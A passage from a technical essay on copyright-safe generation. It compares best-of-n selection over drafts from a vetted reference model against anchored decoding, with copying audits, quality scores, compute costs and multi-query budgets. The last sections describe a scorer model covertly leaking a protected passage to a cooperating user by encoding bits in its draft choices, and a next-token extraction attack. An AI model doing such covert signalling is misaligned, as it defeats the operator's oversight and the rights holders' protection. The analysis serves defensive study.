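An operator therefore has to test the reference model first, using prompts of every length that the service accepts. Llama-3.1-70B copied one of 50 passages from a *Harry Potter* novel when given the first 20 tokens of each, and 31 when given the first 150. Longer prompts do not always reveal more copying. OLMo-2-13B, a model trained on open data, copied six passages at 150 tokens but three at 200. The six openly licensed models copied none at any prompt length from 20 to 200 tokens.

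### Auditing by sampling

To limit the probability of near-copies, an auditor has to sample the reference model. If none appear in N independent drafts, then with 95% confidence

p(E | x) ≤ 3/N, and therefore q(E | x) ≤ 3n/N.

To certify a limit of 1% per response with n = 64, an auditor needs 19,200 clean drafts. Vijayavallabh estimates that this takes 0.12 hours on an A100 processor for one work, and about 11,900 hours for a catalog of 100,000 works. A limit of one in a million would take 192 million drafts and about 1,200 hours per work. The audit is feasible because the multiplier is only 64, compared with e^40 for a windowed limit of 40 nats.

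Each audit covers one event and one prompt, usually the beginning of the work. To cover a fixed list of P prompts, the auditor has to sample each one and replace the 3 in the formula with ln(20P), which is 7.6 for 100 prompts. An attacker can still use a prompt outside the list. The ln n budget also holds for that prompt, but the auditor has no estimate of the reference model's risk on it.

### Judged quality

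Vijayavallabh compared the method with anchored decoding on the 500 ordinary prompts used to test installments. TinyComma-1.8B was the reference model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was the stronger model, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose among 64 drafts. Two other language models, Phi-3.5-mini and the more consistent Gemma-2-27B, judged the responses against Llama's own, with no human ratings.

With Phi as the scorer, choosing among 64 drafts raised the average score by 0.102 over a single draft (95% interval 0.078 to 0.126), while anchored decoding at 0.5 nats per token changed it by −0.003 (−0.025 to 0.019). With Gemma as the scorer, the gains were 0.176 and 0.015, respectively. At 0.5 nats per token, the certificate for anchored decoding does not rule out the median protected window in 63% of responses. Choosing among drafts had both a higher score and a far stronger guarantee.

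Part of the advantage may come from the scorer, which anchored decoding does not use. But when Vijayavallabh used the same scorer to choose among 16 anchored-decoding responses to trivia questions, accuracy did not reliably improve.

At 10 nats per token, anchored decoding runs the stronger model almost unchanged, and its certificate is vacuous. Choosing among drafts still gained more than anchored decoding, by 0.051 (0.016 to 0.086) with Phi as the judge and 0.055 (0.003 to 0.108) with Gemma. This result is fragile because the scorer chose an empty draft for 41 prompts, and counting those as losses reduces the Phi difference to 0.016 (−0.025 to 0.056). The original difference is also not significant after correcting for the study's 21 comparisons.

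The ranking also depends on how the operator runs the stronger model. The table gives the score for choosing among drafts minus the score for anchored decoding, according to Phi, with 95% intervals:

| Stronger model | k = 0.5 | Largest budget tested |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, continuing text | 0.120 (0.096 to 0.144) | 0.066 (0.040 to 0.092) |
| Llama 8B, chat template | 0.120 (0.093 to 0.147) | −0.138 (−0.167 to −0.107) |
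| Llama 8B, temperature 0.7 and repetition penalty | 0.033 (0.008 to 0.057) | −0.073 (−0.096 to −0.052) |
| Llama 70B base model, continuing text | 0.127 (0.103 to 0.150) | 0.104 (0.080 to 0.129) |

The largest budget was 20 nats per token for the 70B model and 10 for the others. With the chat template, which formats prompts as in Llama's training, anchored decoding first won reliably at 3 nats per token. In the third row, the advantage at k = 0.5 is no longer reliable after subtracting each method's own baseline. At a budget of 1 nat per token, anchored decoding also won by 0.033 (0.013 to 0.053) on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions.

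Anchored decoding won reliably only at budgets where the bound was vacuous for the median window. An operator who needs a certificate for such passages therefore has good reason to choose among drafts. If measured protection without a certificate is acceptable, the stronger model may give better answers.

The advantage at low budgets also held with a cap of 1,000 tokens, where choosing among 64 drafts beat anchored decoding at k = 0.5 by 0.104. On the 163 prompts where the chosen draft was longer than 200 tokens, choosing among 64 drafts improved on a single draft by 0.092 (0.057 to 0.127).

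### Throughput and latency

On a server that runs only the reference model, generating 64 drafts one after another takes 21.8 times as long as generating one anchored-decoding response. This figure matters for a busy service, where each draft uses capacity that could serve another user. Scoring took only about 9% of the time in Vijayavallabh's main timing test, so the way to reduce the total time is to draw fewer drafts.

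A single user may still get an answer sooner, because the server can generate all the drafts in parallel and never has to run the stronger model. One request took 0.51 times as long as anchored decoding with Llama 8B and 0.22 times as long as anchored decoding with Llama 70B. With eight requests at once, the ratios rose to 1.69 and 0.70.

At roughly equal compute, choosing among complete drafts raises Phi's score less than anchored decoding does. Two drafts used 0.68 times as much compute as one anchored-decoding response at 10 nats per token, and the gain in score was 0.033 smaller (0.003 to 0.063).

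### The limits of the reference model and the scorer

Choosing among drafts cannot supply knowledge the reference model lacks. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-n returns only outputs the original model could produce, and that its chance of finding a rare one depends on that output's probability and the number of draws. On trivia questions, the best result from choosing among 64 TinyComma drafts was 19.0% correct. Anchored decoding matched Llama's own accuracy of 61.8%, but only at 20 nats per token.

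The method does better when the reference model is sometimes right. On school mathematics problems, Vijayavallabh took a majority vote over 32 answers from Comma-7B, which raised accuracy from 32.0% to 54.6% with a budget of 3.47 nats. All of the gain came from the 439 of 500 problems that the model also solved at least once in 32 separate attempts.

A weak scorer can fail to choose the good drafts. When Qwen chose among the same 32 answers, accuracy rose only to 38.0%. In biographies by TinyComma, about 4% of the claims in Qwen's chosen drafts were correct, no better than in a single draft. The most accurate of the 64 drafts averaged 51% correct claims.

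Comma-7B is the largest openly licensed model that passed Vijayavallabh's copying test, but it is far less capable than the best current models. Vijayavallabh does not know where a vetted reference model as capable as those would come from. Training one on the stronger model's outputs could bring back the risks the certificate is meant to exclude.

### When good drafts become rare

On a long task, there may be no good draft among the n. Let γ be the probability that one draft is good. To find at least one good draft with probability 1 − δ, the system needs about ln(1/δ)/γ drafts. If γ falls exponentially with length, so that γ = e^(−aT), then

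n ≈ ln(1/δ) · e^(aT), and K = ln n ≈ aT + ln ln(1/δ).

The number of drafts therefore grows exponentially with length and the budget grows linearly. Suppose that the reference model has a 50% chance of getting each 100-token step of a task right, and one mistake ruins the response:

| Tokens | Chance of a good draft | Success with 64 drafts | Drafts for 95% success | Budget (nats) | Tokens generated |
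|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | nearly 100% | 5 | 1.6 | 500 |
| 500 | 3.1% | 87% | 95 | 4.6 | 47,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.098% | 6% | 3,067 | 8.0 | 3.1 million |
| 2,000 | 0.0001% | 0.006% | 3.1 million | 15.0 | 6.3 billion |

Each extra 100 tokens doubles the number of drafts but adds only 0.69 nats to the budget, less than a hundredth of the divergence from imitating Llama on ordinary text. Compute therefore becomes a constraint long before the budget does.

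If the system can check each step before writing the next, generating eight drafts for each of ten steps yields a successful 1,000-token response 96% of the time. This takes 8,000 generated tokens instead of 3.1 million, but it raises the budget from 8.0 nats to 20.8.

The system could instead keep drawing until a draft is good. As with other unlimited retries, the budget is then ln(1/γ) in both KL divergence and max-divergence, where γ is the acceptance rate. At 1,000 tokens in the example, the system needs 1,024 draws on average and a budget of 6.9 nats. It still needs a maximum number of draws for prompts where good drafts are rare or impossible.

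Beirami and colleagues prefer best-of-n because it improves the score more for a given KL divergence, but it can do worse than another method when measured by max-divergence. For example, a system can beat a random draft 90% of the time, by the scorer's own ranking, if it takes the best of nine drafts or redraws until one is in the top 20%. Best-of-nine has a lower KL divergence than redrawing (1.31 nats against 1.61) but a higher max-divergence (2.20 nats against 1.61). Redrawing also takes five drafts on average instead of nine.

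Matching the stronger model's whole distribution is harder than finding one good draft. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses a result by Block and Polyanskiy that sets a minimum number of drafts for any method that samples only the reference model. For the two-symbol models at 1,000 symbols and an error of 1%, the minimum is hundreds of trillions of drafts.

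### Many queries as one long output

A user who sends m queries receives, in effect, one long output in m parts. Each response multiplies the likelihood ratio by at most n, so the whole conversation is at most n^m times as likely as under the reference model, and the budget is m · ln n. This holds even if the user bases each query on earlier answers. Regenerating a response counts as another query.

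With 64 drafts per query, the budget stays below 159.8 nats, the median for a 50-token window, for up to 38 queries. The bound after 38 queries is a weak 17%, so an operator who wants it below one in a million has to stop at 35. With eight drafts per query, the budget stays below the same median for up to 76 queries. For a 10-token window with 64 drafts per query, it stays below that window's median for only seven.

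These limits apply to a passage that leaks in pieces over several responses. The probability that any single response contains the whole window is at most m · n times the reference model's probability of producing it in one response. For a window at the start of a response, this bound is still below 10^−60 after 10,000 queries.

A scorer with access to a passage could leak it in pieces to a cooperating user, for example by using its choice of drafts as a secret code. In Vijayavallabh's test, such a code carried about 4 bits per response, so leaking a compressed 50-token window would take about 360 responses.

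In a simpler attack, the user asked for the next token of a passage in each query, and the scorer picked the draft with the most suitable first token. After 50 queries the budget was 207.9 nats, which made the certificate vacuous for 88 of 100 windows, but the attack reconstructed none of them. The correct next token appeared among the 64 drafts in only 12% of queries.

Users can combine their responses, so an operator who does not trust the scorer has to apply a single limit to the whole group of users who might cooperate. For a public service, that could mean 38 queries in total across all users.

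The limit is unnecessary in practice if the scorer has never seen the protected text and takes no instructions from the user, because it then has no means of steering its choices toward the passage. The proved bound remains m · ln n because the certificate provides no way to check these conditions. The operator has to verify them from the scorer's training data and the way the system runs the scorer.

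Qwen does not qualify, because it reads the prompt and may have been trained on protected books. Vijayavallabh replaced it with Comma-7B, which scored the drafts without the prompt. The gain then fell from 0.102 to 0.041 (0.017 to 0.065) in Phi's scores, and there was no reliable gain in Gemma's.
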